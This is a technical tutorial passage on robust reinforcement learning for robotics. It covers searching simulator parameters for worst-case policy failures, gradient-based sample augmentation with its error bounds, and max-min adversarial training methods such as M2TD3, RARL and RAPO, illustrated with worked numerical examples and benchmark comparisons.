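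Some of the failures that such a search finds are unavoidable for any policy. In about 20% of the scenarios from Hanselmann and colleagues, even a rule-based expert with full information could not find a safe solution, so they removed these before using the rest for training. *ReGentS* (Yin, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to recorded traffic with up to 32 road users and added rules to avoid generating unavoidable collisions. The equivalent check for physical parameters is to train a second policy at the worst c and see how well it does there. At c = 1.5 in the worked example, a policy with k = 1.5 scores −1, so the k = 1 policy's return of −1.290 shows a weakness of that policy.

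Which situations are hard also depends on the policy, as in the worked example. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained each of two driving systems on dangerous scenes aimed at that system, which cut their collision rates from 28.0% to 12.2% and from 37.5% to 19.2%. Training on adversarial scenes aimed at no particular system gave rates of 19.1% and 38.8%, so it helped only the first. The untargeted scenes also came with a different kind of training label, so targeting may not explain the whole difference. Still, the search is worth repeating whenever the policy changes.

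### Looking for many failures instead of one

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, sample parameter values, favouring those that are both plausible and damaging, because they argue that looking only for the most severe failure gives an incomplete picture. The algorithm proposes each new value by following the gradient and adding random noise, then accepts or rejects it with a probability chosen so that the sample follows the intended distribution.

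The noise helps the search escape local minima. In the worked example, a search stuck at c = 0.9 has to get past c = 1, where the return is only 0.009 higher, so a little noise is enough. The rejection step helps with bad gradients because it can reject a huge step that doesn't help the search.

Dawson and colleagues tested search methods with and without gradients on 12 simulated environments with 4 to 1,280 uncertain parameters. They judged each method by how rarely the policies failed after retraining on the failures it found. The gradient methods did better in tasks without cameras. In tasks with cameras, ordinary gradient search was no better than a black-box method, possibly because objects that hide one another make image gradients erratic, but the sampler Dawson and colleagues developed still worked well.

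Each method had the same number of simulations, but computing gradients made a simulation 1.1 to 4.7 times slower, so equal computing time would have narrowed the gap. On a one-tenth-scale car, retraining against the failures found in simulation reduced failures from five in 20 trials to one in 20.

### When to do without gradients

With few parameters, a grid is often the better choice. Suppose a gradient search takes 20 steps from each of 10 starting points. With three parameters and finite differences, each step needs six evaluations for the gradient and one for the new point, so the search needs 1,400. The earlier grid, with ten values per parameter, needs only 1,000, covers the whole parameter range, and can't get stuck in a local optimum. With ten parameters, the gradient search needs 4,200 evaluations, while the grid needs 10 billion, which is far too many.

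Random search needs no more points to reach the worst 5% of the set when there are more parameters, but points in that 5% can do much less damage than the worst point. By the same calculation as for random starts, 59 random points have a 95% chance of including one from the worst 5%, whether there are three parameters or a hundred. Suppose each parameter, scaled to run from −1 to 1, lowers the return in proportion to its value, and all matter equally. With three parameters, every point in the worst 5% causes at least 55% of the largest possible loss, but with a hundred that minimum falls to about 9%, because the effects of random values mostly cancel out. The gradient points straight to the worst corner in both cases.

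Random points are good enough when failures are common. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024), random search needed 182 environments on average to make a driving controller fail. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) spread 10,000 simulations evenly over eight parameters of a robot arm's task, including the friction and mass of the object it had to pick up. A grid with that many points would have only about three values per parameter. It then concentrated another 10,000 simulations on the region where the arm succeeded 30–70% of the time. This maps the boundary between success and failure, which can be more useful to an engineer than a single worst point. The whole project, including 10,000 runs on a second arm, took under 14 hours on one graphics card.

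Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the returns measured so far, then tests a point where the model predicts a low return or where its prediction is very uncertain. It suits problems where each simulation is slow and there are only a few parameters. With hundreds of parameters, the model has too little data to be much help, which may be why Bayesian optimisation did no better than random search against the driving network.

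Gradients are also useless where the return is flat. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) predicts this for one of its benchmarks, which has discrete dynamics. *Dynasto* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm to search over 11 starting conditions for a driving test, partly because genetic algorithms can mix continuous and discrete values.

Failures are hardest to find when they are rare and the outcome is only pass or fail, because nearly every simulation gives the same result. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested simulated humanoids that had to stay standing from varied starting poses. The median humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. To find these falls faster, they used data from earlier versions of the same policy, which fell far more often. They trained a network on those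 falls to predict which poses were dangerous, then repeatedly drew a batch of poses and ran the one with the highest predicted risk. The median number of episodes needed to find a fall dropped to 33. Computing time fell by a smaller factor, from 77 hours to 76 minutes, including 70 minutes to train the predictor. The method depends on the final policy failing in similar ways to its predecessors, so it can miss a weakness that appeared late in training.

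| Method | Number of parameters | Smoothness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Up to about three | Not needed, if the grid is fine enough | Cost multiplies with each parameter |
| Random search | Any, but best with few | Not needed | Misses extreme combinations |
| Bayesian optimisation | A few | Return should change gradually | Its model needs enough data to fill the space |
| Projected gradient | Any, and strongest with many | Needs a useful slope | Local minima and flat regions |
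| Rare-event search | Any that the predictor can handle | Not needed | Needs examples of similar failures |

For a handful of physical constants, a practical compromise is to evaluate a few hundred random points and start a gradient search from each of the ten worst. The random points make it less likely that every search starts in the wrong place, and the gradient moves the worst ones to the edge of the set. In the worked example, the worst of just five random points has a 99.6% chance of lying above c = 1.1, and a search that starts there goes to c = 1.5.

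## Making training samples for nearby parameters from gradients

The gradients used above to test a policy can also produce training data, by turning a transition recorded at one value of c into an approximate transition at a nearby value. Chapman and colleagues proposed this method, called context sample enhancement. It lets an agent that has acted only at the nominal parameters also train on samples for nearby values.

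Earlier papers also used derivatives to make extra training samples. *Efficient Differentiable Simulation of Articulated Bodies* (Qiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) used derivatives with respect to the action. In control engineering, *A Sensitivity-based Data Augmentation Framework for Model Predictive Control Policy Approximation* (Krishnamoorthy, 2020) trained a function to imitate a controller that picks each action by solving an optimisation problem. Solving the problem for every training state is slow, so Krishnamoorthy solved it for some states and used the derivatives of each solution to estimate the right action at neighbouring states.

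### Moving one transition to a new parameter value

Suppose the environment is deterministic, with next state f(s, a, c), and the agent has recorded a transition at the nominal value c₀. The method keeps s and a and predicts the next state and reward at c₀ + Δc:

new s′ = s′ + ∂f/∂c · Δc

new r = r + (∂R/∂c + ∂R/∂s′ · ∂f/∂c) · Δc.

The reward can change directly, for example because c includes a goal, or indirectly, because the next state is different.

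This section uses the dynamics of the worked example, c·s + a, but the reward is now −s′², so it depends on the next state. With s = 2, a = −1 and c₀ = 1, the next state is 1 and the reward is −1. The derivative of the next state with respect to c is s = 2, and the derivative of the reward with respect to the next state is −2s′ = −2, so the predicted reward is −1 − 4Δc.

| New c | Predicted next state | Predicted reward | True reward |
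|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.60 | −0.64 |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | −1.40 | −1.44 |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | −1.80 | −1.96 |
| 1.5 | 2 | −3.00 | −4.00 |

The predicted next states are exact because the dynamics are linear in c. The predicted reward is too high by s²Δc² whether c goes up or down, and at c = 0.5 the prediction is positive, which is impossible for this reward.

Some of this error is easy to avoid. The task's designer usually has a formula for the reward, and evaluating it at the predicted next state gives the correct −1.96. If the simulator can also restart from any stored state, it can rerun the step at the new c without approximation. Derivatives are more useful when the recorded transitions come from a real machine and only the correction comes from a model. Expensive hardware is one motivation for Chapman and colleagues, but they ran all their experiments in simulation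 and did not compare their method with rerunning single steps.

The method assumes that the agent sees c, that c stays constant during an episode, and that the reward is not random. The derivatives of the transitions and rewards with respect to c must exist and be Lipschitz, and the agent must observe them at every transition. For the pendulum and cart tasks below, Chapman and colleagues derived them symbolically from the equations of motion and solved the resulting equations alongside the originals. The sensitivity starts from zero at every step because the method only needs the effect of a change in c on the next state. This avoids the long products that made whole-episode gradients explode.

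Contacts are still a problem. For the earlier box at rest on a slope, the derivative with respect to friction is zero, so the method produces samples in which the box stays still at any lower friction, and the agent would learn that low friction is harmless. Krishnamoorthy had a similar problem when a change of state altered which constraints were active, and discarded the extra samples that crossed such a boundary. Here, that would mean discarding a sample if the new c could start or stop a contact or a slide.

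### Training on the altered samples

The full procedure is short:

1. Run the current policy at the nominal parameters and store the transitions.
2. Draw a batch of stored transitions.
3. For each one, draw a random Δc no longer than a chosen radius ε.
4. Replace the next state and reward with the predicted ones, and the label c₀ with c₀ + Δc.
5. Update the critic and the policy on the altered batch.
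6. Repeat, with a fresh Δc whenever a transition comes up again.

The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from data the current policy did not produce. The critic then approximates the solution of what Chapman and colleagues call the context-enhanced Bellman equation:

Q(s, a, c) = E[ new r + γ·Q(new s′, a′, c) ],

where a′ is the policy's action in the new next state when it sees c. This is the ordinary Bellman equation, but with the linearised transitions and rewards in place of the true ones. At c = c₀ the two equations are identical.

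If transitions are random, the equation linearises their probabilities instead. A probability of 0.05 that falls by 1 per unit of c would become −0.05 at Δc = 0.1, so the method sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Chapman and colleagues define the equation for this case but generate samples only for deterministic environments.

They also explain the effect of the altered samples in a simpler case, where a network learns a known function of c by supervised learning. Once the network fits well at c₀, training on the altered samples penalises, to leading order, the squared difference between the network's derivative with respect to c and the true derivative. A critic trained at a single c lacks this constraint, which is why the weight w in the earlier example was arbitrary. Samples labelled c = 1.1 would determine w. An adversary could then get a usable ∂Q/∂c from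 a critic whose original data all came from one environment, although nobody seems to have tried this.

The altered samples still start from states the policy visited at c₀. At c = 1.55, the state in the worked example grows instead of shrinking, so the agent would have to evaluate those larger states without any transitions that start from them.

### Error bounds

For a fixed policy in a deterministic environment, Chapman and colleagues prove that the solution of the approximate equation differs from the true Q by at most a constant times ‖c − c₀‖². Their proof has two parts. Taylor's theorem bounds the one-step errors in the next state and the reward by a constant times ‖c − c₀‖², provided that the second derivatives are bounded. A stability theorem then limits how far these errors can grow over an episode. If the rewards of two environments differ by at most δ_R and their next states by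 at most δ_T, their Q-functions differ by at most

1/(1 − γ) · [ δ_R + γ(1 + L_π)·δ_T·B / (1 − γ·max(1, L_f(1 + L_π))) ].

L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants. L_f bounds how much the next state can change per unit change in the state and action, and L_π bounds how much the policy's action can change per unit change in the state. B bounds the reward and its slope.

The next table uses the worked example to show what linearising each step achieves. It gives the value from s = 1 for the policy with k = 0.5, using the reward −s′². The last column instead extrapolates the whole return linearly from c = 1, using its slope dV/dc.

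| c | True value | Linearised step by step | Linearised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −0.533 | −0.518 | −0.489 |
| 1.2 | −0.877 | −0.805 | −0.656 |
| 1.4 | −2.989 | −2.399 | −0.989 |
| 1.5 | −10.000 | −7.500 | −1.155 |

Linearising each step is far more accurate because the Bellman equation still compounds the effect of c over the episode. The example's dynamics are exactly linear in c, which favours the method. Even so, the error grows faster than the square of Δc as c approaches the point where the return diverges. Doubling Δc from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the error by 4.8, and doubling it again to 0.4 multiplies the error by 8.3.

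A further theorem bounds how far the trained policy can be from optimal in the real problem. It assumes that the trained policy is within ε of optimal in the approximate problem at every c in some set, that the approximate and true Q-functions differ by at most δ for every sufficiently smooth policy, and that some equally smooth policy is within ε of optimal in the real problem. The trained policy is then within 2δ + 2ε of optimal in the real problem at every c in the set. The proof compares these two policies. Each one's value differs by at most δ between the real and approximate problems, which contributes 2δ. The trained policy is at most ε worse than the other policy in the approximate problem, and the other policy is at most ε worse than the optimum in the real problem, which contributes 2ε. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 1.2.

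A policy that is nearly optimal at every c in a set also has nearly the best possible worst-case return over that set. So if the conditions held over the whole uncertainty set, this method would produce a robust policy without an adversary.

### When the conditions hold

The stability theorem requires

γ < 1/(L_f(1 + L_π)).

If the Lipschitz constants L_f and L_π are both 1, the discount factor γ must be below 0.5. A reward ten steps away would then count for less than 0.1% of the same reward now, compared with about 90% at the usual γ = 0.99. For γ = 0.99, the product L_f(1 + L_π) must stay below 1.0101. If L_f is 1, this limits L_π to about 0.01, so the policy can barely change with the state.

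*Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) calls the same condition "very demanding and often unrealistic" and shows that it can matter even in a one-dimensional system with no choice of action. The state grows by 15% per step until it reaches a limit of ±1, and the reward equals the state. The slope of the value function at s = 0 is about 7.3 for γ = 0.75 but infinite for γ = 0.9, so no Lipschitz bound exists for γ = 0.9.

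They also prove that the value function keeps some smoothness if the states and actions are bounded and the environment and policy are Lipschitz. The difference in value between two states is then at most a constant times their distance raised to the power α, for any positive α below both 1 and −log γ / log(L_f(1 + L_π)). With γ = 0.99 and L_f(1 + L_π) = 2, α must be below 0.0145. Making the error in the next state 1,000 times smaller would then reduce the bound by only about 10%.

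The approximation can be good even when the condition fails. For k = 0.5 and c = 1, the formula requires γ < 0.667 because it allows for a policy that pushes the state further away. The policy in the table above pushes the state back and halves it at every step, so the table is valid at γ = 0.9. The condition does fail in practice. In Chapman and colleagues' pendulum task, a small deviation from upright grows by about 3.5% per step with the motor off. The theorem would therefore need γ below about 0.97 for any policy, but they trained with 0.99.

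Contacts can break the assumptions. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022), which relies on similar constants for Q, notes that grazing contacts can make the dynamics discontinuous and leave such a constant undefined. It reports that this did not substantially limit its method in practice, because the method explores and updates in steps large enough for an average slope to suffice.

### The cliff-walking test

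To check the error rate without noise from training, Chapman and colleagues solved both equations exactly in the 5-by-6 cliff-walking grid, with a nominal slip probability of 0.1 and γ = 0.9. They computed the largest difference in Q at each of 100 values of c and plotted it against the change in c on logarithmic axes. A line through the first ten points had a slope of about 2 for both reward functions, so doubling a small change roughly quadruples the error.

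This test checks only the linearisation of the rewards, because the transition probabilities are already linear in the slip probability and linearising them introduces no error. The theorem for random transitions also does not apply at γ = 0.9. Its discount condition is stricter than the deterministic one. In a grid where the same move from two distant cells leads to entirely different cells, it requires γ to be below a threshold that is at most 0.25.

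A slope of 2 also doesn't show how large the error is. One reward function gives −100/c for falling off the cliff and 1/c² for reaching the goal, or −1,000 and 100 at c = 0.1. At c = 0.2 the true rewards are −500 and 25, but linearising from c = 0.1 gives 0 and −100, so the approximate problem punishes the agent for reaching the goal and not for falling. With the other reward function, which gives (1 + c)^−1.5 for reaching the goal, the linearised goal reward at c = 0.2 is only 1.6% too low.

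### Experiments with trained policies

For the remaining tasks, Chapman and colleagues trained 10 policies per method and averaged each policy's return over 64 trajectories. The baseline trained only at the nominal parameters. Local randomization, a form of domain randomization, ran whole episodes at random parameters near the nominal ones. Its data were therefore exact, while enhancement used approximations, and Chapman and colleagues treated it as an idealised benchmark. Local randomization and enhancement both drew their parameter changes from a sphere of radius 0.1. Most tasks used soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy algorithm.

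| Task | What varied in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleDirection | Direction and strength of a drift | Enhancement about equal to randomization, both far above the baseline |
| PendulumGoal | Gravity | Both above the baseline |
| PendulumGoal | Goal torque | Both above the baseline; enhancement far ahead of randomization above 0.6 |
| PendulumGoal | Length | All similar |
| PendulumGoal | Mass | All similar up to about 1.6, then the baseline best and randomization worst |
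| CheetahVelocity | Target speed | Both above the baseline at most speeds; above 2.6, the baseline best and randomization worst |
| AntDirection | Target direction | Enhancement similar to randomization, but worse between 3.5 and 5 radians |

SimpleDirection is close to an ideal case for the method. The next state is s′ = s + a + c, the reward is the dot product s′·c, and training uses c = (0, 0). Every reward there is zero, so the baseline has nothing to learn from. The derivative of the reward with respect to c is s′, which gives the direction to move. For a change in c of length 0.1, the predicted reward is off by only 0.01.

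The cheetah and ant tasks need no derivatives of the physics, because c changes only the reward. The ant's reward for moving in a given direction is linear in c, so the altered samples are exact. For the cheetah, changing the target speed by 0.1 from its training value of 2 causes a reward error of at most 0.005 per step. Both tasks involve many contacts between feet and floor, but they do not test whether the method can linearise through a contact.

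The tests varied seven physical parameters across PendulumGoal and CartGoal, a task in which a cart has to balance a pole near a target position. Enhancement clearly beat the baseline on only one of them, the pendulum's gravity. Its large gains came when the goal changed. In CartGoal, the baseline did best when gravity changed, and randomization did best when the pole's length changed. The methods performed similarly when either of the two masses changed, except that enhancement did slightly better when the pole's mass exceeded 1.75. The pendulum result above a mass of 1.6 is a warning for practitioners whose robot may be heavier than expected.

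The parameters' units may explain part of this pattern. CartGoal trains at a gravity of 10 and a pole mass of 0.1, so the same radius lets gravity change by at most 1% but the pole's mass by up to 100%. Scaling the parameters first, as for any gradient method, would have spread the training more sensibly. Chapman and colleagues also note that the gravity values in the test were very far from those in training.

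Enhancement sometimes beat randomization even though randomization used exact data, and the reason is less obvious. It may be because enhancement gives a stored transition a new c each time it is sampled, so the critic trains on many more combinations of state and parameter. The experiments do not separate this effect from others.

### Letting an adversary choose the change

Context sample enhancement draws Δc at random rather than searching for the worst perturbation. Chapman and colleagues did not test an adversarial version, so the analysis below is not based on experimental results.

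For each stored transition, the simplest version would choose the Δc within the allowed radius that minimises the new reward plus γ times the value of the new next state. For the sample with s = 2 and a = −1, and a policy with k = 0.5 that does not take c as input, the slope of this sum with respect to c is −5.16, so the adversary would raise c to 1.1.

The effect of this on training depends on whether the policy and critic see c. If they do, and each altered sample is labeled with its new c, the adversary only determines which parameter values appear most often in the data, and the critic still learns the ordinary value at each c. If they do not see c, the critic learns the value under the step-by-step adversary described earlier. To represent a constant parameter, the adversary would have to choose one Δc for a whole episode using the gradient summed over its steps, which cannot be computed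 from a single stored transition.

The greatest risk is that linearisation error is largest at the edge of the set, where the adversary usually picks its parameters. The error grows with the square of the distance, so moving the edge from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the error there about 25 times as large. With one parameter, the error at the edge is three times the average error of uniform random draws from the whole range. With ten parameters and a ball-shaped set, it is only 1.2 times the average, because most random points lie near the edge.

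An adversary also favours parameter values where the linearisation error makes the reward look worse than it is. In cliff-walking with the steep rewards, it would choose c = 0.2 because the linearised goal reward there is −100, and the agent would learn to avoid a goal whose true reward is 25. In the worked example, the error instead makes the reward look better than it is. Training at c = 1.5 would use a reward of −3 when the true reward is −4, so the policy would be trained for less damage than it will encounter.

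Where the simulator allows it, the safest remedy is to use the gradient only to choose Δc and then simulate the step at the new parameters. Linearisation error can still lead the adversary to choose a bad Δc, but it no longer corrupts the training data. *An Improved Data Augmentation Scheme for Model Predictive Control Policy Approximation* (Krishnamoorthy, 2023) instead adds correction steps after the linear prediction until the sample reaches a chosen accuracy, so the error bound no longer depends on the size of the neighbourhood. That result concerns a controller's optimisation problem, and applying it here would require evaluating the true dynamics at the new c, which would save less computation.

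If neither is possible, the radius has to be small enough to keep the samples accurate at the states in question. In the worked example, keeping the reward error below 0.05 limits Δc to about 0.22 at s = 1 and 0.11 at s = 2. Both the error and the sensitivity to c grow with s², so an adversary that concentrates on the most sensitive states would also use the least accurate samples.

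## Training against the worst parameters

Once a search can find the parameters that hurt a policy most, the policy can train on them. Max-min training looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return:

max over π of [ min over c in U of J(π, c) ].

We can solve this by hand for the worked example. Suppose c can lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.5 and the policy does not observe it. The return from s = 1 depends only on the distance between c and the gain k, so the most robust gain is the midpoint, k = 1.2. Its worst return is −1.088, at both ends of the range. The best policy for the nominal c = 1 has k = 1 and a worst return of −1.290.

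### The training loop

A neural-network policy has no such formula, so most methods repeat three steps:

1. Hold the policy fixed and move c within U to lower the return.
2. Run episodes at the new c.
3. Update the policy to raise its return at that c.

If one value c* is strictly worse than all others for the current policy, and the return is smooth, then the gradient of the worst-case return with respect to the policy's weights is the ordinary policy gradient at c*. For example, with k = 1, c* is 1.5, and raising k improves both the return at 1.5 and the worst-case return at a rate of 1.498 per unit. The third step relies on this property, which allows any standard reinforcement learning algorithm to update the policy.

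The first step has to find the real worst case, though, because training against the wrong parameters can leave a policy less robust than training without an adversary. The earlier gradient search from c = 0.98 ended at the wrong edge, 0.9. Training at c = 0.9 would move k from 1 to 0.9 and lower the true worst-case return from −1.290 to −1.479.

### How the two sides can chase each other

A perfect adversary can do the same damage if both sides move too far in each round. Suppose the adversary always picks the worst c for the current policy, and the policy then trains until it is optimal at that c. The table compares this with a policy that moves k by only 0.05 per round.

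| Round | k, full retraining | Worst return | k, small steps | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.290 | 1.00 | −1.290 |
| 1 | 1.50 | −1.479 | 1.05 | −1.223 |
| 2 | 0.90 | −1.479 | 1.10 | −1.168 |
| 3 | 1.50 | −1.479 | 1.15 | −1.124 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −1.479 | 1.20 | −1.088 |

With full retraining, k jumps between 0.9 and 1.5 forever, and every policy after the first is less robust than the one trained without an adversary. With small steps, k reaches 1.2 and stays near it.

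The jumping happens because no pair of k and c is an equilibrium, where neither side could improve its result by changing its own value. If k is chosen first, the best score the policy can guarantee is −1.088, whereas if c is chosen first, the policy can set k = c and score −1. An equilibrium exists if the adversary picks 0.9 or 1.5 with equal probability, because k = 1.2 is the best reply to that mixture and both values of c lower its score equally. Several of the methods below get a similar effect by using more than one value of c.

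Full best responses can fail to converge even when an equilibrium exists. Tanabe and colleagues give the function y² − x² + αxy, where one side picks x to raise it and the other picks y to lower it. At x = y = 0, neither side can do better by changing its own variable alone. But the best responses are x = (α/2)·y and y = −(α/2)·x, so with α = 3 each round multiplies y by −2.25, and x and y move further from zero. If both sides instead take gradient steps at the same time, they converge to zero, provided the step size is below about 0.31.

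### Early designs

*Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* (ARPL; Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) trained policies for four simulated tasks while changing physical parameters such as mass and friction during episodes. At each step, with a probability that rose from 0 to 0.5 during training, the procedure drew new parameters between 0.5 and 1.5 times their nominal values and then shifted them along a gradient.

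They used the gradient of the squared size of the policy's action instead of the gradient of the return, reasoning that larger actions can lead to instability. Their gradient exists only if the policy receives the parameters as input, and it can point in a direction that doesn't lower the return. In the worked example, the policy a = −c·s acts more strongly as c rises, so the adversary would raise c, even though the policy scores −1 at every value of c.

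ARPL's results varied so much between runs that Mandlekar and colleagues trained 15 agents of each type and reported only the one with the best learning curve. A single ARPL run could therefore easily do worse than the reported results. Agents trained with random or adversarial parameter changes coped with changed mass and friction far better than agents trained at the nominal parameters. The adversarial agents tended to score somewhat higher than the random ones, but Mandlekar and colleagues say it is unclear whether adversarial changes to the dynamics bring a substantial benefit over random ones.

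The researchers expected robust policies to use less control effort, based on a theorem about linear systems. On the pendulum, effort fell from 1.413 for the nominal agent to 0.015 for the adversarial one, though random changes already brought it down to 0.028. On the hopping robot, however, it rose from 2.152 to 4.608, so low effort is not a reliable sign of robustness.

Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) in the same year. Its adversary applies forces to the robot and is itself a learner, rewarded with the negative of the policy's return. The policy and the adversary train in alternating blocks, with one fixed while the other learns. RARL needs no derivatives from the simulator, but the alternation exposes it to the chase described above.

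Chen and colleagues reimplemented RARL for their 2026 benchmark, and their settings suggest how much an adversary may have to be limited. On the hopping robot, the adversary pushes the foot with up to 5 newtons, and the policy and adversary take equal turns training. In a car-racing task, one version gives the adversary a 300,000-step warm-up, trains the policy for five blocks for each of the adversary's, and sets the force to zero with probability 0.5. Domain randomization combined with soft actor-critic led their tests of changed dynamics, outperforming RARL, but RARL ran on different base algorithms, so the ranking doesn't isolate the adversary's effect.

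In 2019, Abdullah and colleagues returned to physical parameters with a new way to limit the adversary. Their method, Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning, compares the next-state distributions under the altered and nominal parameters using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The average squared distance may not exceed a budget ε. In a deterministic simulator, this average is the mean squared difference between the two next states. In the worked example, it equals Δc² times the average of s², so if the average of s² is 1, a budget of 0.09 lets c change by up to 0.3.

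Close to the nominal parameters c₀, the limit is approximately an ellipse, ½·Δcᵀ·H·Δc ≤ ε, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average squared distance. If g is the gradient of the return, the most damaging point on the ellipse, to first order, is

c = c₀ − √(2ε / gᵀH⁻¹g) · H⁻¹g.

In the worked example, H = 2 and g = −1.498, which gives c = 1.3. With this formula, the attack no longer depends on the parameters' units, because recording motor strength as a percentage changes g and H together. But the ellipse reflects how strongly each parameter affects the next state, not how uncertain an engineer is about it. The attack can still move a parameter measured to within 1% a long way if its immediate effect is small.

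Abdullah and colleagues first used neural networks to represent the altered dynamics, but the adversary produced pendulums whose angle changed without any angular velocity. They ruled out such impossible physics by restricting the adversary to the simulator's own parameters. In their largest experiment, the adversary controlled 21 parameters of a running robot, using the random-direction gradients described earlier. They report that their method earned higher average returns on altered simulators than RARL and standard algorithms did.

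### M2TD3: a critic that takes c as input

Tanabe and colleagues designed M2TD3 for parameters that stay constant during an episode but that the policy can't observe. The adversary takes its gradient from a critic Q(s, a, c), as described earlier. Training works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, draw c at random. At first the draws cover the whole uncertainty set evenly. Later they cluster around the current candidates for the worst c, more and more tightly.
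2. Store each transition together with its c, and train the critic on random samples from this store.
3. For each candidate, average the critic's value over a batch of stored states, and find the candidate with the lowest average.
4. Move the policy to raise that value and, at the same time, move that candidate to lower it. The other candidates stay where they are.
5. Replace a candidate with a random new one if it has come too close to another or has rarely been the worst.

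The even draws at the beginning give the critic data from the whole set. Tanabe and colleagues also smooth the critic with respect to c, which should reduce small ripples like the one that earlier gave an accurate critic the wrong slope.

The worked example shows why one candidate is not enough. If k starts at 1 and the candidate at 1.1, the candidate moves up to 1.5 and k follows. When k reaches 1.5, both gradients are zero and training stops at a policy whose worst return is −1.479. With two different candidates, one ends up at 0.9 and the other at 1.5, the edges of the range. k then increases whenever the return is worse at 1.5 and decreases whenever it is worse at 0.9, so it settles around 1.2.

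Tests on a pendulum with an uncertain pole mass support this. Over ten training runs each, the worst-case return averaged 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. The standard errors are around 100, so the difference between five and ten could be due to chance. With five candidates, the average fell to 541 without the rule that replaces candidates that are rarely the worst, but it did not fall without the rule that replaces candidates that are too close together.

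### M2TD3 against randomization

The main experiment used 19 tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, each with one to three uncertain parameters. Tanabe and colleagues trained ten policies per method and task, then tested each policy on a grid of ten evenly spaced values per parameter, with 30 episodes at each grid point. M2TD3 and domain randomization both used TD3 as their base algorithm. The table shows five of the tasks.

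| Task | Worst case, M2TD3 | Worst case, randomization | Average, M2TD3 | Average, randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two parameters | 4,130 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
| InvertedPendulum, one parameter | 822 | 318 | 966 | 932 |
| Hopper, two parameters | 533 | 468 | 2,510 | 1,890 |
| HalfCheetah, one parameter | 3,140 | 3,190 | 3,890 | 5,930 |
| HalfCheetah, one parameter, smaller range | 5,270 | 6,760 | 6,000 | 8,110 |

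M2TD3 had better worst-case performance in 13 of the 19 tasks, and randomization did in the other 6. The gap exceeded two standard errors in seven of M2TD3's 13 tasks and in one of randomization's 6, HalfCheetah with the smaller range. Randomization had better average performance in 13 of the 19 tasks.

Max-min training can do worse than randomization even on worst-case return, and Tanabe and colleagues suggest this is because the max-min optimisation settles on a mediocre policy. When the parameter range is small and the return changes little across it, a policy with a good average also has a good worst case, and the average is easier to optimise. In the worked example, training on c drawn uniformly between 0.9 and 1.5 also gives k = 1.2, by symmetry, so the two objectives agree exactly. It therefore makes sense to train with randomization before setting up an adversary and check how much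 the return varies over the parameter set, because an adversary adds little when the variation is small.

The M2TD3 paper also compares the method with other adversarial methods, using a version of M2TD3 rebuilt on DDPG, an older and weaker algorithm than TD3. This version had a better worst case than a DDPG version of RARL in all 19 tasks. RARL's adversary was adapted to choose the same physical parameters as M2TD3's instead of forces, and the main remaining difference was that RARL alternated its updates.

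The base algorithm mattered at least as much as the adversary. On the one-parameter Ant task, M2TD3 had a worst-case return of 3,840 with TD3 as its base algorithm and 1,280 with DDPG. Plain randomization with TD3 reached 3,510. Comparisons of robust methods can therefore easily mislead when the methods run on different base algorithms.

### Spreading the adversary over many simulators

Kim and Sreenath's robust adversarial policy optimization (RAPO) replaces the single worst c with a weighted collection of simulators that have different physical parameters. To score a simulator, RAPO runs single steps in it and averages the critic's values for the resulting states. If all simulators start with equal weight, a simulator with score h gets a new weight proportional to exp(−β·h). The weights stay equal when β = 0, and a very large β puts almost all the weight on the lowest-scoring simulator.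 RAPO sets β so that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and starting weights equals a fixed value.

Suppose there are three simulators, with c = 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, and the score is the full return. With k = 1 and β = 5, the weight of c = 1.5 rises from a third to 65%. The other two simulators still have some weight, so training doesn't move the policy all the way to k = 1.5. The policy stops changing at k = 1.2, where c = 0.9 and c = 1.5 have equal weights.

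RAPO also makes the critic's targets pessimistic. It samples several possible next states and gives more weight to those with low values, again within a KL budget. If two next states are equally likely and have values of 0 and −1, a moderate setting raises the weight of the bad one to 88% and lowers the expected value from −0.5 to −0.88. A small network predicts how strongly to tilt the weights in each situation, so RAPO doesn't have to solve an equation for this at every step.

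Kim and Sreenath trained a simulated walking robot with parameters between 0.8 and 1.2 times their nominal values and tested it between 0.5 and 1.5 times, changing mass, inertia, friction or motor torque one at a time. RAPO roughly matched PPO, a standard algorithm, inside the training range and had the most stable returns outside it. Removing either the reweighting or the learned tilt made the policy less robust, and removing both made it the least robust.

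In a harder test, a quadrotor had to move a load on a cable along a set path. Training covered loads up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 m. The altered test used a 0.5 kg load and a 1 m cable, with disturbances up to twice as strong. The EPOpt method trains on the worst fraction of randomly drawn environments.

| Method | Crashes in altered test | Error in altered test (cm) | Error in training range (cm) |
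|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

The errors exclude episodes that ended in a crash, which makes the methods that crashed most look more accurate than they were. Kim and Sreenath say the crash rates are based on 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers. With zero crashes in 20 episodes, the true crash rate could be as high as about 14%. The altered test also used only one combination of load and cable, without a search for the worst one. Still, RAPO's error is much lower, and it lost almost no performance inside the training range. It needs more computation per step because it runs every simulator in the collection.

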